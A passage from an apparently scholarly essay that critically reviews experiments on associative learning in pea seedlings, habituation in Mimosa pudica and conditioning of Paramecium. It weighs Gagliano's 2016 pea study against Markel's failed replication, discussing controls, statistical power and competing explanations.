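The team ran a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, to see whether learning depends on a plant's daily rhythm. They raised the seedlings with 12 hours of light at 21 °C and 12 hours of darkness at 17 °C, but started the "day" at different hours for different groups. They continued the temperature cycle in the mazes to keep the plants' internal clocks on time in the dark. They trained all groups at the same hours by the laboratory clock, always with fan and light together. These hours fell during the day for the "Light" group, during the night for the "Dark" group, and from late day into night for the "Light-Dark" group.

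This time the team also used two mirror-image schedules, so the last light was on the left for some seedlings and on the right for others. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Group | Controls that grew towards the last light | Test seedlings that grew towards the fan, away from the last light |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 of 10 | 11 of 18 |
| Light-Dark | 6 of 13 | 8 of 17 |
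| Dark | 7 of 10 | 3 of 15 |

The Light group repeated the first result, with p = 0.002 against its controls. The same team ran it in the same kind of maze, and it lacked the same control, because again no seedling met the fan on the test day without having had it paired with light. With this group included, 28 of the 44 seedlings trained in their daytime grew away from the side last lit (two-sided p ≈ 0.10 against chance). The data weakly favour learning, since more than half the seedlings did so in each of the three daytime groups, whereas fewer than half would have if the fan had only partly cancelled the effect of the light.

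In the other two groups, the test seedlings did not differ significantly from their controls. The Light-Dark controls split almost evenly, so the last light had no visible effect on them, leaving little for learning or a fan to override.

The Dark group is more informative, and its results count somewhat against disruption. Twelve of its 15 test seedlings grew towards the side where the light had last been, with a fan blowing from the other side, so the moving air did not make them grow in random directions. If disruption explains the daytime results, a breeze must disrupt growth by day but not by night. That is possible, since many plant responses follow a daily rhythm, but nobody had predicted it. Gagliano's team must similarly assume that peas learn, or use what they have learned, only by day. They suggest that this is an adaptation, because looking for light is most useful in daylight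 hours.

The team has described these groups in two ways. The 2016 paper says that learning succeeded only when it took place in the plant's own daytime. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) later replied to Markel in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that light was not an effective US at the other times, so associative learning could not show up. The second description is more cautious, because if the US does not work, a failure to see conditioning is no evidence about whether the plant can learn.

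### From peas to all organisms

The 2016 paper calls its result the first unequivocal evidence that plants learn by association, and says that the seedlings anticipated both when and where light would arrive. However, the observers recorded only which arm each seedling was in the next morning, which doesn't show whether the seedling expected light at any particular time. The paper also proposes, based on seedlings of a single pea variety, that associative learning is "a universal adaptive mechanism shared by all organisms" and that it may have evolved separately in plants and animals.

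Gagliano has since argued that plants must have feelings because they learn by association. In a passage that Taiz and colleagues quote, she argues that such learning requires an organism to sort cues by "a dynamic internal value system", which she takes to be a system of feelings and experiences. She thus accepts the conclusion that a critic of reinforcement definitions regards as absurd. Her argument relies on a strong version of premise 3, on which conditioning always involves an inner evaluation. The maze provides no separate evidence for that premise, because a direct chemical link between breeze and bending could still explain the result even if all 26 test seedlings had grown as their training predicted.

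## Why did the pea replication fail, and what does the failure show?

Kasey Markel repeated the pea experiment with more than four times as many seedlings and found no significant sign of learning. This does not clearly refute the original result, because Markel's seedlings also grew towards light less reliably. In the 2016 experiment, every seedling trained in its daytime and then left undisturbed grew towards the arm where it had last had light, but only about two-thirds of Markel's did. If light barely attracted them, a breeze that signalled light could not have attracted them much either.

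### What Markel copied and what changed

Markel kept the maze, the three-day training schedule, the time of day and the strength of the blue light. As in 2016, some seedlings were trained with the fan and light together and others with them apart. Markel randomized whether each seedling's last light was on the left or the right, so a general bias toward one side could not be mistaken for learning, as it could have been in the first 2016 experiment.

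The replication also had to use a different pea variety. The 2016 team grew Massey Gem, which Markel could not get in the United States, so Markel used a related variety, Green Arrow. The original paper does not name its lamps or fans. According to Discover, Markel emailed Monica Gagliano six times before, during and after the experiment and got no reply. Gagliano told the magazine that she had missed the emails while she was away a lot and no longer working at the university. Markel therefore chose the lamps and fans without her help. These fans moved air at 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second throughout the maze, down one arm and up the other, so a seedling could have told which side the fan was on only from the breeze's direction, not its strength.

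Andrew Zink and Robyn Crook, biologists at San Francisco State University, had posted comments raising serious concerns about the 2016 paper's design. Markel thanks them for ideas and, according to Discover, adopted improvements they had suggested.

The scoring was stricter in the replication than in the 2016 study, where one of the two observers had set up the test. Markel took the seedlings out of the growth chamber, removed the fans and lights, lined up the mazes in random order and left the room. Someone with no other part in the experiment then recorded which arm each seedling had entered. A seedling counted only if it had grown more than five millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other.

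Three new groups of seedlings had light alone during training, from the same changing sides as the other seedlings. On the test day, one group had no fan, one had a fan opposite the side of the last light, and one had a fan on the same side as the last light. The two groups with a fan test whether it merely disrupts growth towards the last light, which the 2016 design had no control for.

Markel put 480 seedlings into mazes, in four runs of 120, but excluded 41% of them and counted 283. Most of the excluded seedlings had either entered an arm before the test day or still not reached one by the end of it. In a few cases a light or fan had come loose during training. Exclusions could bias the result if they were uneven across groups, but in the four main groups they ranged only from 35% to 38%. Markel excluded half the seedlings across the three new groups. The 2016 paper does not mention exclusions,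 so readers can't tell whether that team had the same problem.

### The results

*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* uses Fisher's exact test to compare each test group with its controls, as the 2016 paper did. The p-value was 0.335 for seedlings trained with fan and light together (61 test seedlings and 60 controls) and 0.387 for those trained with fan and light apart (42 test seedlings and 40 controls). The table's counts for the four main groups are the whole numbers that reproduce these p-values.

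| Training | Fan on the test day | Seedlings | Grew towards the last light | Grew away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light together | Opposite the last light | 61 | 38 (62%) | 23 |
| Fan and light together | None (controls) | 60 | 43 (72%) | 17 |
| Fan and light apart | On the side of the last light | 42 | 20 (48%) | 22 |
| Fan and light apart | None (controls) | 40 | 23 (58%) | 17 |
| Light alone | None | 27 | 16 (59%) | 11 |

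In both pairs of groups, the seedlings with a fan grew away from the last light more often than their controls, as expected if they had learned. The differences were nine or ten percentage points, compared with 62 and 69 in 2016.

The control results are more surprising. *Can plants learn* (Giffin, 2022) calls them perhaps the most damning finding of the replication. In the 2016 study, all 29 daytime controls, counting the Light group of the second experiment, grew towards where the light had last been, compared with 66 of the 100 controls in Markel's main groups. If both sets of seedlings had the same tendency to do this, a gap this wide would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. So the plants, equipment or procedure must have differed between the two laboratories in a way that affected even seedlings that had no fan on the test day.

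The last light did affect where Markel's seedlings grew, but much less reliably than in 2016. Across all the groups without a fan, 82 of 127 seedlings (65%) grew towards it (p ≈ 0.001). Markel understates this effect, describing it as slight and finding it significant in only one group (p = 0.0243). Fisher's test compares two groups, so to test one group against chance Markel seems to have compared it with an imaginary group of the same size that split evenly, which treats the 50% as if it were a noisy measurement too. In the group Markel found significant, 43 of 60 seedlings grew towards the last light, and comparing that directly with a fixed 50% chance gives p ≈ 0.001.

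This tendency was too weak for the new controls to be of much use. Markel found no significant effect of the fan on seedlings trained with light alone (p = 0.17), but that doesn't rule out the "fan-induced amnesia" that could explain the 2016 results. The fan can only erase a tendency that exists, and even at full strength this one takes 65% of seedlings one way, compared with 50% by chance. With 53 seedlings in the two groups, Markel had little chance of seeing it disappear.

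### Was the light working?

Gagliano and four colleagues replied in September 2020. They wrote that an unconditioned stimulus must always evoke its response, as food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They argued that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning because light had reliably evoked the response in their experiment but not in Markel's. They compared Markel's result to what they had seen in their own seedlings trained outside the daytime.

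Gagliano and colleagues also suggested that stray light caused the replication to fail. They had worked in a completely dark room of 5.3 square metres, with the mazes about 20 centimetres apart. Markel had packed the mazes into a growth cabinet of 1.5 square metres, where light might have leaked from one maze to another or bounced off the walls. Seedlings lit from several directions could then have grown more or less at random.

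In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, published the same day, Markel (2020) grants that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect, but argues that the perfect response in 2016 is what needs explaining. Each training session gave a seedling only an hour of light, often after an hour from the opposite side. Phototropism researchers usually light their plants from one side for three to 24 hours. Dark-grown seedlings of thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after one hour. The light in the maze also came mostly from above, at less than 40 degrees from the vertical, a poor angle for making a plant bend. And growing shoots swing slowly in circles, so a shoot that leaned left after its last light could well be leaning right when it reached the fork many hours later.

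Mannie Liscum, who studies phototropism at the University of Missouri, made a related point to Discover in 2019. A plant left in the dark straightens up because it orients itself by gravity. It should then be growing vertically when it reaches the fork, and enter either arm at random. By this reasoning, Markel's controls behaved roughly as expected, and the 2016 controls did not.

To assess stray light, Markel compared a frame from the 2016 team's video with a photograph of the replication, which looks much brighter. Markel then used histogram matching, which adjusts one image until its spread of light and dark pixels matches the other's, and concluded that most of the difference came from the cameras and their settings. This is weak evidence because the technique makes the two images similarly bright by design, so it is badly suited to finding out which room was brighter, even with blue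 lights of the same nominal strength in both rooms as a common standard. A light meter reading from inside a maze would have been better evidence.

Markel conceded that the tighter spacing produced more background light. But all the lights came on together, so no stray light reached the seedlings during their hours in the dark. While the lights were on, the stray light may have slightly blurred the direction of the much stronger light in each seedling's own maze. Neither side tested the explanation by growing some seedlings close together and others far apart.

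Both sides also used the controls to judge whether light worked as an unconditioned stimulus, but the controls measure this only indirectly. To check that food works on a dog, a researcher would see whether the dog salivates while eating, not whether it salivates the next day. The equivalent for a pea is whether it bends while the light is on, and neither team measured that. The 2016 pilot with a stationary light came closest. Markel tried the same thing, but trouble with the new equipment made the data untrustworthy. In the published correspondence with the reviewers of *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel says that a stationary light should have been part of the study, because it would have helped to explain the low rate of growth towards the light. If the seedlings had ignored even a stationary light, Gagliano's objection would have been decisive. If they had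 all grown towards it, that would have shown that the equipment was sound and that the peas did not retain the direction of one hour's light.

### What could 60 seedlings a group have detected?

The power of an experiment is the probability of getting a significant result if the effect being tested for exists. Larger groups increase power, and Markel's groups were larger than the test groups in the first 2016 experiment, which had 13 seedlings each. But power also depends on the size of the effect, and a weak response to light reduces the effect that learning can have.

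Let $c$ be the share of undisturbed controls that grow towards the last light, and let $t$ be the share of trained seedlings that learn what the fan means. Suppose that a seedling that has learned follows the fan's signal exactly as reliably as a control follows the last light. The test puts the signal on the other side, so a seedling that has learned grows towards the last light with probability $1-c$. One that hasn't learned does so with probability $c$, like a control. The difference between the controls and the trained group is then

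$$c - \bigl[t(1-c) + (1-t)c\bigr] = t(2c-1)$$

In 2016, $c$ was 1, so the difference was equal to $t$, or 62 points for the seedlings trained with fan and light together. With Markel's 65% for $c$ and $t$ still at 62%, the trained group should grow towards the last light 46% of the time, and the difference falls to 0.62 × 0.30, or about 19 points. With 60 seedlings in each group, Fisher's test would detect this difference only about half the time. For the seedlings trained with fan and light apart, with $t$ at 69% and about 40 in each group, it would detect the expected difference about 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection in the first comparison, Markel would have needed around 120 seedlings per group after exclusions, or about 200 to begin with.

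The answer is sensitive to $c$. The controls for the larger comparison followed the last light 72% of the time, not 65%. If that was their true tendency, the expected difference is 27 points and the power is about 80%, the level researchers usually aim for. Overall, the larger comparison, but not the smaller one, had a fair chance of detecting a learning effect as large as the one reported in 2016.

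In the two comparisons combined, 45 of 103 test seedlings grew away from the last light, compared with 34 of 100 controls. The difference is about ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 23. By the formula, that is compatible both with no learning and with about 70% of the seedlings having learned.

Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the fan might merely have wiped out the effect of the last light. In that case, half of the test seedlings would have grown towards that light. If 62% of the seedlings had learned, 46% of all the test seedlings would have grown towards it. Telling those two percentages apart reliably would take well over a thousand test seedlings. With a perfect response to light, the figures would be 50% and 38%, which are much easier to distinguish. The weak light therefore made learning hard to detect,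 and would have made it even harder to distinguish from a mere loss of the light's effect.

### The variety, the lamps and the age of the seedlings

Markel doubted that the change of variety mattered. Learning by association would depend on many genes, so one variety of pea is unlikely to have it while a close relative lacks it. That argument about learning is reasonable, but the replication went wrong at an earlier stage, in the plants' response to light. A slightly weaker response in Green Arrow than in Massey Gem could explain the failure even if Green Arrow can learn, and Markel accepts that such a difference is possible.

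In tomatoes, a single mutation accounts for dramatic differences in how plants cope with continuous light, Cvrčková notes in *Associative learning in plants*, a commentary in the journal *Biocell*. But her main suggestion is that differences in how the seedlings were raised before training may have mattered. Gagliano's team raised theirs under cold white fluorescent lamps. Markel used red and blue LEDs, balanced to approximate white light, which lacked some of the wavelengths that plants perceive, such as green. The balance of colours affects how plants grow and how they respond to later stress, and several days of near-total darkness is a severe stress for a seedling. According to Cvrčková, the seedlings were also younger in the original study, at three to four days old, than in the replication, at five to eight.

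For these reasons, Cvrčková would call Markel's study an attempt at reproduction, not a replication. This seems too strict. Nosek and Errington count a study as a replication if either outcome would have changed confidence in the original claim, and Markel's study meets that standard. If two-thirds of the Green Arrow seedlings had grown where the fan pointed while the controls all grew toward where the light had last been, Gagliano's supporters would surely have welcomed the result, regardless of which lamps were used to raise the seedlings.

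The commentary offers no new data on peas, so the lamp explanation remains a guess, like the stray-light one. It also draws attention to a weakness in such explanations. If peas learn only when grown under the right sort of lamp, learning probably does little for them outdoors.

### Has anyone tried again?

The Minimal Intelligence Lab (MINT Lab) at the University of Murcia, led by the philosopher of science Paco Calvo, planned a follow-up study. The US Office of Naval Research funded the project, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The lab planned to use seeds and methods supplied by the 2016 paper's corresponding author, publish its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, test more plants, and photograph the seedlings at intervals as they grew.

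In both earlier studies the mazes were opaque pipes, so nobody saw what a seedling did between the start of training and the moment it came out. The photographs were meant to fix this. A large, repeatable difference between seedlings with and without a fan would be informative even if nobody had watched them, so the lab exaggerates when it says in its project description that opaque mazes make it impossible to accept or reject associative learning. But a shoot's final position doesn't show how it got there. A seedling that bent towards the signalled arm as soon as the fan came on would look the same as one that was circling and happened to reach the fork on that side. Time-lapse photographs could distinguish the two, and would also show whether seedlings bend during their hour of light, which Gagliano and Markel disagreed about.

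In *A case study of learning in plants*, Ponkshe, Calvo and colleagues describe 11 issues they met while trying to repeat the pea experiment, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to the apparatus and the design, and propose solutions. They do not report a successful replication. A new test with the original team's seeds would bear directly on the disagreement about varieties, but their lab appears not to have published one by late 2026.

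No one else seems to have done so either. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication of *Learning by Association in Plants*, Markel's, and records it as failed. A review from June 2026, *Plant cognition after Darwin*, reports no developments in the dispute since the contributions of Markel, Gagliano and the Murcia group. (The review says 50% of Markel's plants grew towards the fan. By the counts above, it was 43 of 103, or 42%.) Researchers have since reported learned associations in other plants, and some present their results as support for the pea study. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, for example, says its findings confirm Gagliano's. But that study measured gene activity in tomatoes after ultrasound and drought, so it can't show whether a breeze directs the growth of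 a pea plant.

Only one replication has been published in ten years, but other laboratories may have tried. Markel told Discover that journals had rejected the paper because repeating someone else's study was not innovative enough, and other failures may have gone unpublished for the same reason. In the same article, Liscum wondered whether people had tried and failed, or had never tried because they didn't believe the result. Markel took the lack of any follow-up from Gagliano's own laboratory as a sign that the team did not really stand by its findings. The team defended them in a 2020 reply, but presented no new data.

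### Where the burden of proof lies

Markel's result removes much of the support for the claim that peas can learn, mainly because of its controls. It does not show that peas cannot learn, and Markel has never said that it does, because the seedlings responded too weakly to the light. If the 2016 controls had followed the last light only as often as Markel's did (about seven of the ten in one comparison and six of the nine in the other), the same test seedlings would have given p-values of about 0.21 and 0.19. Believing the original finding therefore requires believing that peas normally respond perfectly to an hour of light under the published conditions, and the one independent attempt to get that response failed.

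Gagliano's objection also counts against the 2016 paper's description of its method. If the experiment works only when every control follows the last light, the description has to include whatever makes them do so. The paper did not mention the spacing of the mazes, which the team later thought might be crucial. Researchers who have seen the effect are best placed to find the missing condition, and they could begin by testing only the controls, which requires no fans or conditioning.

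Other reviewers have reached a similar conclusion about plants in general. Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa, who study learning and emotion in honeybees, found that the reports of associative learning in plants either lack essential controls or do not replicate, and concluded that nobody has yet demonstrated it. They were responding to an article in which Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin proposed learning as a marker of sentience in plants. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, complained that Calvo and Segundo-Ortin had not accepted the full burden of proof for an extraordinary claim in that article. The claim that peas learn is less extraordinary than the claim that they feel, so it should need less evidence, but it still needs more than one positive experiment that an independent laboratory could not repeat.

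If the reductio rests on peas, the critic of reinforcement definitions shares Gagliano's burden of showing that peas can learn. A philosopher who defines valence by reinforcement can resist the argument by replying that nobody has yet established this. The philosopher does not have to prove that peas cannot learn, and Markel's data could not prove it. However, a single well-powered experiment with working controls could show that peas do learn, and the reply would then fail.

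## Has learning been shown in any other plant?

A critic who can't rely on peas might turn to *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant. It folds its leaves within seconds of a touch or jolt, probably as a defence against animals that eat it. Experimenters can watch this as it happens, instead of waiting overnight for a seedling to grow. Comparative psychologists, who study learning across species, began trying to condition the plant in the 1960s.

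### The first conditioning experiments

Holmes and Gruenberg (1965) may have made the first formal attempt to condition a plant, according to Abramson and Chicas-Mosier. They paired a light touch on a leaflet with an electric shock at the base of the plant. After four days, they found no conditioned response to the touch. Holmes and Yost (1966) had no success either.

Haney (1969) used a change in light as the cue and a touch as the unconditioned stimulus. The plants gave some conditioned responses, but Haney had no control groups. Armus (1970) also reported conditioning in a similar experiment with one control, a group that received the two stimuli in reverse order, so that the change in light came too late to signal the touch. Levy and colleagues (1970) then failed to reproduce Haney's results, which casts doubt on Armus's as well.

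*Mimosa* folds its leaves at night and opens them by day, so a change in light might move the leaflets on its own. An unpublished experiment by a researcher named Thomas handled this problem better. Thomas switched on a light and touched selected leaflets, then compared these plants with others that received the light alone or the two stimuli in alternation. Only the paired plants showed conditioning. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, who heard about the experiment from Thomas directly, want someone to repeat it with controls for pseudo-conditioning.

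In 2018 Adelman reviewed the whole literature, most of it from the 1960s. *Debunking a myth* summarises the review as finding mixed results, with none of the positive ones replicated. Armus is at most a weak exception, with one success and one failure at repeating an uncontrolled experiment.

The negative results are not conclusive either. A *Mimosa* leaf takes about 15 minutes to recover after folding, which limits the number of trials per day, so four days of pairings may have been too few.

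Evidence of instrumental learning would help the critic more, because Rolls's definition requires an organism to act for a reward. In 2016, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier knew of no instrumental experiments on *Mimosa*, but they suggested one in which a sensor detects a leaf opening or closing, and the movement triggers a puff of air or a change in the light.

### Dropping the plants

Habituation in *Mimosa* has a longer history. The philosopher Gustav Fechner described the plant's weakening response to repeated stimuli in 1848, as the article *G. T. Fechner (1848)* recounts, and the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer studied it experimentally in 1873. Holmes and Gruenberg let drops of water fall on a leaflet until it stopped closing. When they then touched it with a finger, it closed.

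In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues used a much larger jolt. They fitted each of 56 potted plants into a holder on a steel rail, raised it 15 centimetres and let it fall onto a foam base, which made all its leaves fold. The drops came in trains of 60, five or ten seconds apart. Each plant went through six trains in about six hours and a seventh after a test for fatigue, making 420 drops in a day. Before and after each train, an observer measured three leaves on each plant from tip to tip.

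Half the plants lived in dim light and half in brighter light. Folded leaves photosynthesise up to 40% less, and the plants in dim light had less energy to spare, so the team expected them to stop folding sooner.

During the first train, leaves began to reopen after only four to six drops, while the drops continued. By the end of training they had stopped closing altogether. As expected, the plants in dim light reopened faster and more fully. A single drop had no such effect. Untrained plants dropped once in the morning responded much the same when dropped again eight hours later.

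To test for fatigue, the team shook each plant for five seconds on a plate at 250 revolutions per minute, which made the leaves fold. Ten minutes later the team put the plants through a final series of drops, and by the end their leaves were about as open as before the shake.

### Habituated, exhausted or no longer sensing the drops?

In the commentary *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica*, Robert Biegler objected that the plants might have been exhausted. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, report the further complaints that the experiment omitted several of the standard criteria for habituation and included tests that were not among them. They answer that they never meant to test every criterion, and that earlier researchers had already examined some of the missing ones in *Mimosa*. They also point out that Biegler offered no new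 data and admitted that exhaustion does not easily explain all the results.

Their main argument is that exhausted leaves could not have folded when the plants were shaken. This rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly exhausted leaf might still respond to a strong stimulus after it had stopped responding to a weaker one. Both stimuli fold a fresh plant's leaves, but the shaking may still have been stronger, since the plate turned about 20 times in those five seconds.

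Exhaustion could also explain why the plants in dim light stopped folding sooner. The team saw this as adaptive because these plants needed to keep their leaves open, but plants with less energy should also tire faster.

The reply is mistaken about sensory adaptation. It says that the plants "responded again" to the drops after the shake, and so could still perceive them. But the response it refers to was keeping their leaves open, and a plant that no longer sensed the drops would also have kept its leaves open. The usual test requires the organism to respond to the new stimulus and then to the original one. These plants folded when shaken, but the team's measurements do not show that they folded in response to the drops that followed.

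According to the reply, *Mimosa*'s habituation is "not uncertain at all". Abramson had been more cautious a year earlier, when he and Chicas-Mosier wrote that sensory adaptation would be hard to separate from habituation in *Mimosa* until researchers had tried a wide range of intervals between stimuli. They also wrote that it was critical for an independent laboratory to repeat the 2014 experiment.

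Several tests could separate the explanations:

- **Swap the stimuli.** Train half the plants with drops and half with shakes of matched strength, then test each group with both. General exhaustion would weaken the response to both stimuli, while habituation should mainly affect the one used in training.
- **Vary the strength.** Animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones. If folding tires the plant, a stronger stimulus should wear it out at least as fast.
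- **Wait, then record the first drop.** Fatigue and sensory adaptation should fade with rest. If trained plants keep their leaves open at the first drop several days later, while untrained plants of the same age fold, neither can easily explain the difference. A shake afterwards would check that 420 drops had not simply damaged the leaves.

Philip Applewhite (1972) had already varied the interval between stimuli, using detached leaflets kept in water. The leaflets took longer to stop responding when the interval was longer. This is typical of habituation, but fatigue would have the same effect, since a longer interval gives the leaflets more time to recover. Applewhite tried to restore the response with a different stimulus and could not.

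### Do the plants remember for a month?

The 2014 paper became famous mainly for its claims about memory. The team tested trained plants again after six days. Plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as they had been at the end of training, while those in brighter light had lost 23% of the effect.

Gagliano and colleagues measured the leaves only after all 60 drops. Even untrained plants begin to reopen after four to six drops, so a plant that had forgotten everything could have folded at the first drop and reopened long before it was measured. They acknowledge that they can't exclude this for the six-day test, but add that some plants did not fold fully when dropped on the sixth day, and that the rest reopened after two or three drops. This informal observation is the most promising evidence of memory in the paper, but it comes without counts or a comparison with untrained plants of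 the same age.

The team tested a smaller set of plants, about eight trained ones from each light level, after 28 days in the other light level. In the plants moved into brighter light, leaf opening after the first train of this test did not differ significantly from the end of their original training (p = 0.16) or from their very first train, when they had nothing to remember (p = 0.51). Plants in brighter light normally reopen less, so the result may still reflect some memory, but it may equally reflect the plants' age or the dim light they had grown in.

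The plants moved into dim light opened their leaves more than ever. The team argues that this improvement rules out rapid relearning. However, dim light makes even untrained plants reopen more fully. To isolate the effect of training, the team needed untrained plants that were moved the same way and then given a full series of drops, but its controls received only one drop.

The evidence for short-term weakening of the response is therefore much better than the evidence for memory lasting a month. The response does not always weaken, however. According to the review *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, Reed-Guy and colleagues (2017) touched *Mimosa* leaves repeatedly and found that closure time sometimes increased, which suggests sensitisation.

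### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The exhaustion question came up again when Buti, Checcucci and colleagues (2025) at the University of Florence, including Stefano Mancuso from the 2014 team, looked for the genes involved in *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding*. They used the same kind of drop apparatus on 24 plants, leaving eight undisturbed, dropping eight once, and dropping eight repeatedly until their leaves stopped responding. One drop changed the activity of 789 gene transcripts relative to undisturbed plants, and repeated drops changed 4,907, many of them linked to stress.

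The dropped plants also used light less efficiently in photosynthesis. The team suggests that they may have been short of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and that a shortage could limit both photosynthesis and folding. That would support Biegler, but the team did not measure ATP and calls the idea speculative, and photosynthesis had already become less efficient after a single drop. The team also did not shake the unresponsive plants to see whether they could still fold. The changes in gene activity don't show whether the plants learned, because both learning and prolonged stress could cause them.

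This study shared an author with the original and did not test memory, so it was not the independent replication that Abramson and Chicas-Mosier had asked for. The closest to an independent attempt is a bachelor's thesis, *A Study of Habituation Behavior and Pavlovian Conditioning* (Kirkman, 2025), which automated the stimuli and used software to score photographs without information about each plant's group. The plants' response to moving air declined over 30 days, but Kirkman says that the experiment needs more controls to establish habituation. In a second experiment, Kirkman paired changes in air flow with vibration for 28 days. The trained and control groups differed in the size of their unconditioned response. Pavlovian conditioning normally produces a new response to the cue, so this difference is hard to interpret, and Kirkman calls the evidence "preliminary, though still unclear".

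For *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) grew *Mimosa* in 18 cups inside a dark tent. For 74 days, they repeated a three-day cycle of two days with 12 hours of light each, followed by a day of darkness. A camera recorded how much the plants moved. After about 15 days, the plants began to move less in the hours before dawn on the dark day than on the other two, as if they anticipated that the lights would stay off.

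Vishton and Bartosh shortened the "days" to 20 hours to find out whether the plants were tracking time or counting the lit periods. They report that the pattern carried over immediately. The averages are consistent with that, but with only six cycles the difference before dawn was not statistically significant (p = 0.415). They then varied day length at random, and the pattern appeared only on days lasting between 12 and 24 hours.

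After two lit days in a row, the plants may have moved less on the dark day because of the light they had recently absorbed, without anticipating anything. This after-effect could have changed as the plants grew, which would explain why the pattern took time to appear. A second group with the same number of lit and dark days in random order would have tested this, but there was no control group. The plants also touched one another, so the analysis treats all of them as a single subject. Vishton and Bartosh ask for a replication with more controls.

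Other recent work has looked for associations in gene activity. The 2025 study *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* exposed plants to ultrasound and drought together in a single training period. Five days later, one of these stimuli alone produced gene activity like that normally produced by the other. The paper also cites Bhandawat and colleagues, who gave plants 20 minutes of music, 20 of music with heat, and 20 of heat alone. Such results count as Pavlovian conditioning only if the effect depends on the pairing, because an earlier stress can by itself change how a plant reacts to a later one. If learning means a change in what an organism does, the plants' behaviour would also have to change.

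The basic question about conditioning in plants is still whether the effect exists. A 2026 article, *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, suggests that disputes about plant intelligence are less about the evidence than about how to interpret it. That may be true of electrical signalling in plants, which nobody seriously doubts, but not of conditioning.

Habituation is the only kind of learning with a good claim to be established in plants, and only in a modest form. *Mimosa* stops folding its leaves when a harmless stimulus is repeated, but can still fold them in response to a different one. Several researchers have observed this with different stimuli over many decades. Habituation is probably the best explanation, though sensory adaptation remains possible. Nobody has reliably shown Pavlovian conditioning in any plant, and instrumental learning has hardly been tested. Habituation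 does not imply valence under any reinforcement definition, so the *Mimosa* results do not support the argument against such definitions.

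## Were Paramecium cells ever conditioned?

*Paramecium* is a single cell, about a tenth of a millimetre long, that eats bacteria and swims by beating several thousand hair-like cilia. When it bumps into something, it backs away, turns and swims off in another direction, which biologists call the avoiding reaction. It responds almost at once, which is an advantage over plants in conditioning experiments. Psychologists have tried to train it since 1911. If any of them succeeded, critics of defining valence by reinforcement would have a single-celled counterexample with no nervous system.

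### Gelber's baited wire

Beatrice Gelber made the best-known attempts to condition Paramecium. She began them as a psychology graduate student at Indiana University, where she had enrolled in the late 1940s. She wanted to know whether the cells would learn to approach a wire that had repeatedly carried food.

Gelber's abstract for the Indiana Academy of Science, *Investigations of the behavior of Paramecium aurelia* (about 1950), describes two experiments, each with 12 cultures of about 128 cells. She paired the cultures, matching their heredity and environment as closely as she could, and trained one of each pair. Training consisted of 40 trials over about 27 minutes. In each trial, she lowered a platinum wire into the culture for 15 seconds and then waited 25 seconds. In the first experiment the cells were hungry, and she wiped a little bacterial suspension on the wire for a third of the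 trials. In the second she never baited the wire. To test a culture, she left a sterile wire in it for three minutes and counted the cells that clung to it.

| Training | Wire | Bacteria | More clinging at the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baited wire | Yes | On the wire, one trial in three | Yes |
| Clean wire | Yes | None | No |
| No training | No | None | No |
| Unpaired control | Yes | Added apart from the wire | Not in either experiment |

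More cells clung to the wire in the baited cultures than in their untrained partners (p close to 0.005) or in the cultures trained with a clean wire (p < 0.01). The abstract gives these p-values but no average counts. Each group had only six cultures, and the relevant sample size is the number of cultures, because all the cells in a culture shared the same water and anything the training did to that water could have affected all of them.

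Gelber continued this work at the University of Chicago, where she found that cells still clung to a clean wire three hours after training if the trials had been widely spaced, but not if they had come in quick succession. Bees and people also remember better after spaced practice. McConnell (1966), in *Comparative Physiology*, describes her later results with 15 baited trials. Clinging was stronger two or three hours after training than immediately after it, fell sharply at four hours, peaked again at nine and had disappeared by 19. The fall and the second peak may just be noise. McConnell sympathised with Gelber but found them hard to reconcile with what was known of memory in higher organisms.

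She also found that trained cells did not approach the wire when she tested them in the dark. This suggested that they recognised it by sight, perhaps by its shadow or reflection.

### Were the cells gathering around leftover food?

Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, argued in 1957 that the baited wire had left bacteria behind in the water. Cells gather near food, and when food is present they tend to stick to any surface they bump into. A clean wire in the same spot would therefore collect cells even if they had learned nothing. This explanation fits Gelber's first results, since only the baited cultures had received bacteria.

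Jensen carried out Gelber's procedure in distilled water and found many bacteria near the wire but few further away. Gelber had stirred her cultures between trials, but Mingee (2013) reports in *Retention of a Brightness Discrimination Task in Paramecia, P. caudatum* that Jensen tried her swirling technique and found it did not spread the bacteria adequately. Jensen also added bacteria to untrained cultures and saw more cells stick to surfaces. McConnell says these cells clung to a wire, while Gershman and colleagues say Jensen used no wire in this experiment and the cells stuck to the bottom of the slide.

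Gelber replied that she could not reproduce Jensen's findings and estimated that he had used about a thousand times more bacteria than she had. She also objected to his use of distilled water, because it contained no hungry cells to eat the bacteria, and compared this to measuring how much steak is left in a dish when there is no dog in the room. She reported that after training, a wire with food drew a greater response than food alone, so the wire seemed to contribute to the response. Jensen rejected the comparison with a dog and thought *Paramecium* was more like an earthworm blundering into rich soil, but another psychologist pointed out that earthworms can learn.

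Katz and Deterline (1958) then reproduced Gelber's basic effect and tried to remove it. Immediately after the last training trial, they stirred the culture vigorously and put in a clean wire for three minutes. The effect disappeared. In another control group, they exposed untrained cells to a bare wire and then added bacteria, and the cells gathered near the bacteria. Katz and Deterline concluded that Jensen was probably right. McConnell objected that they had no control for the stirring itself, and said that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze immediately after being shaken.

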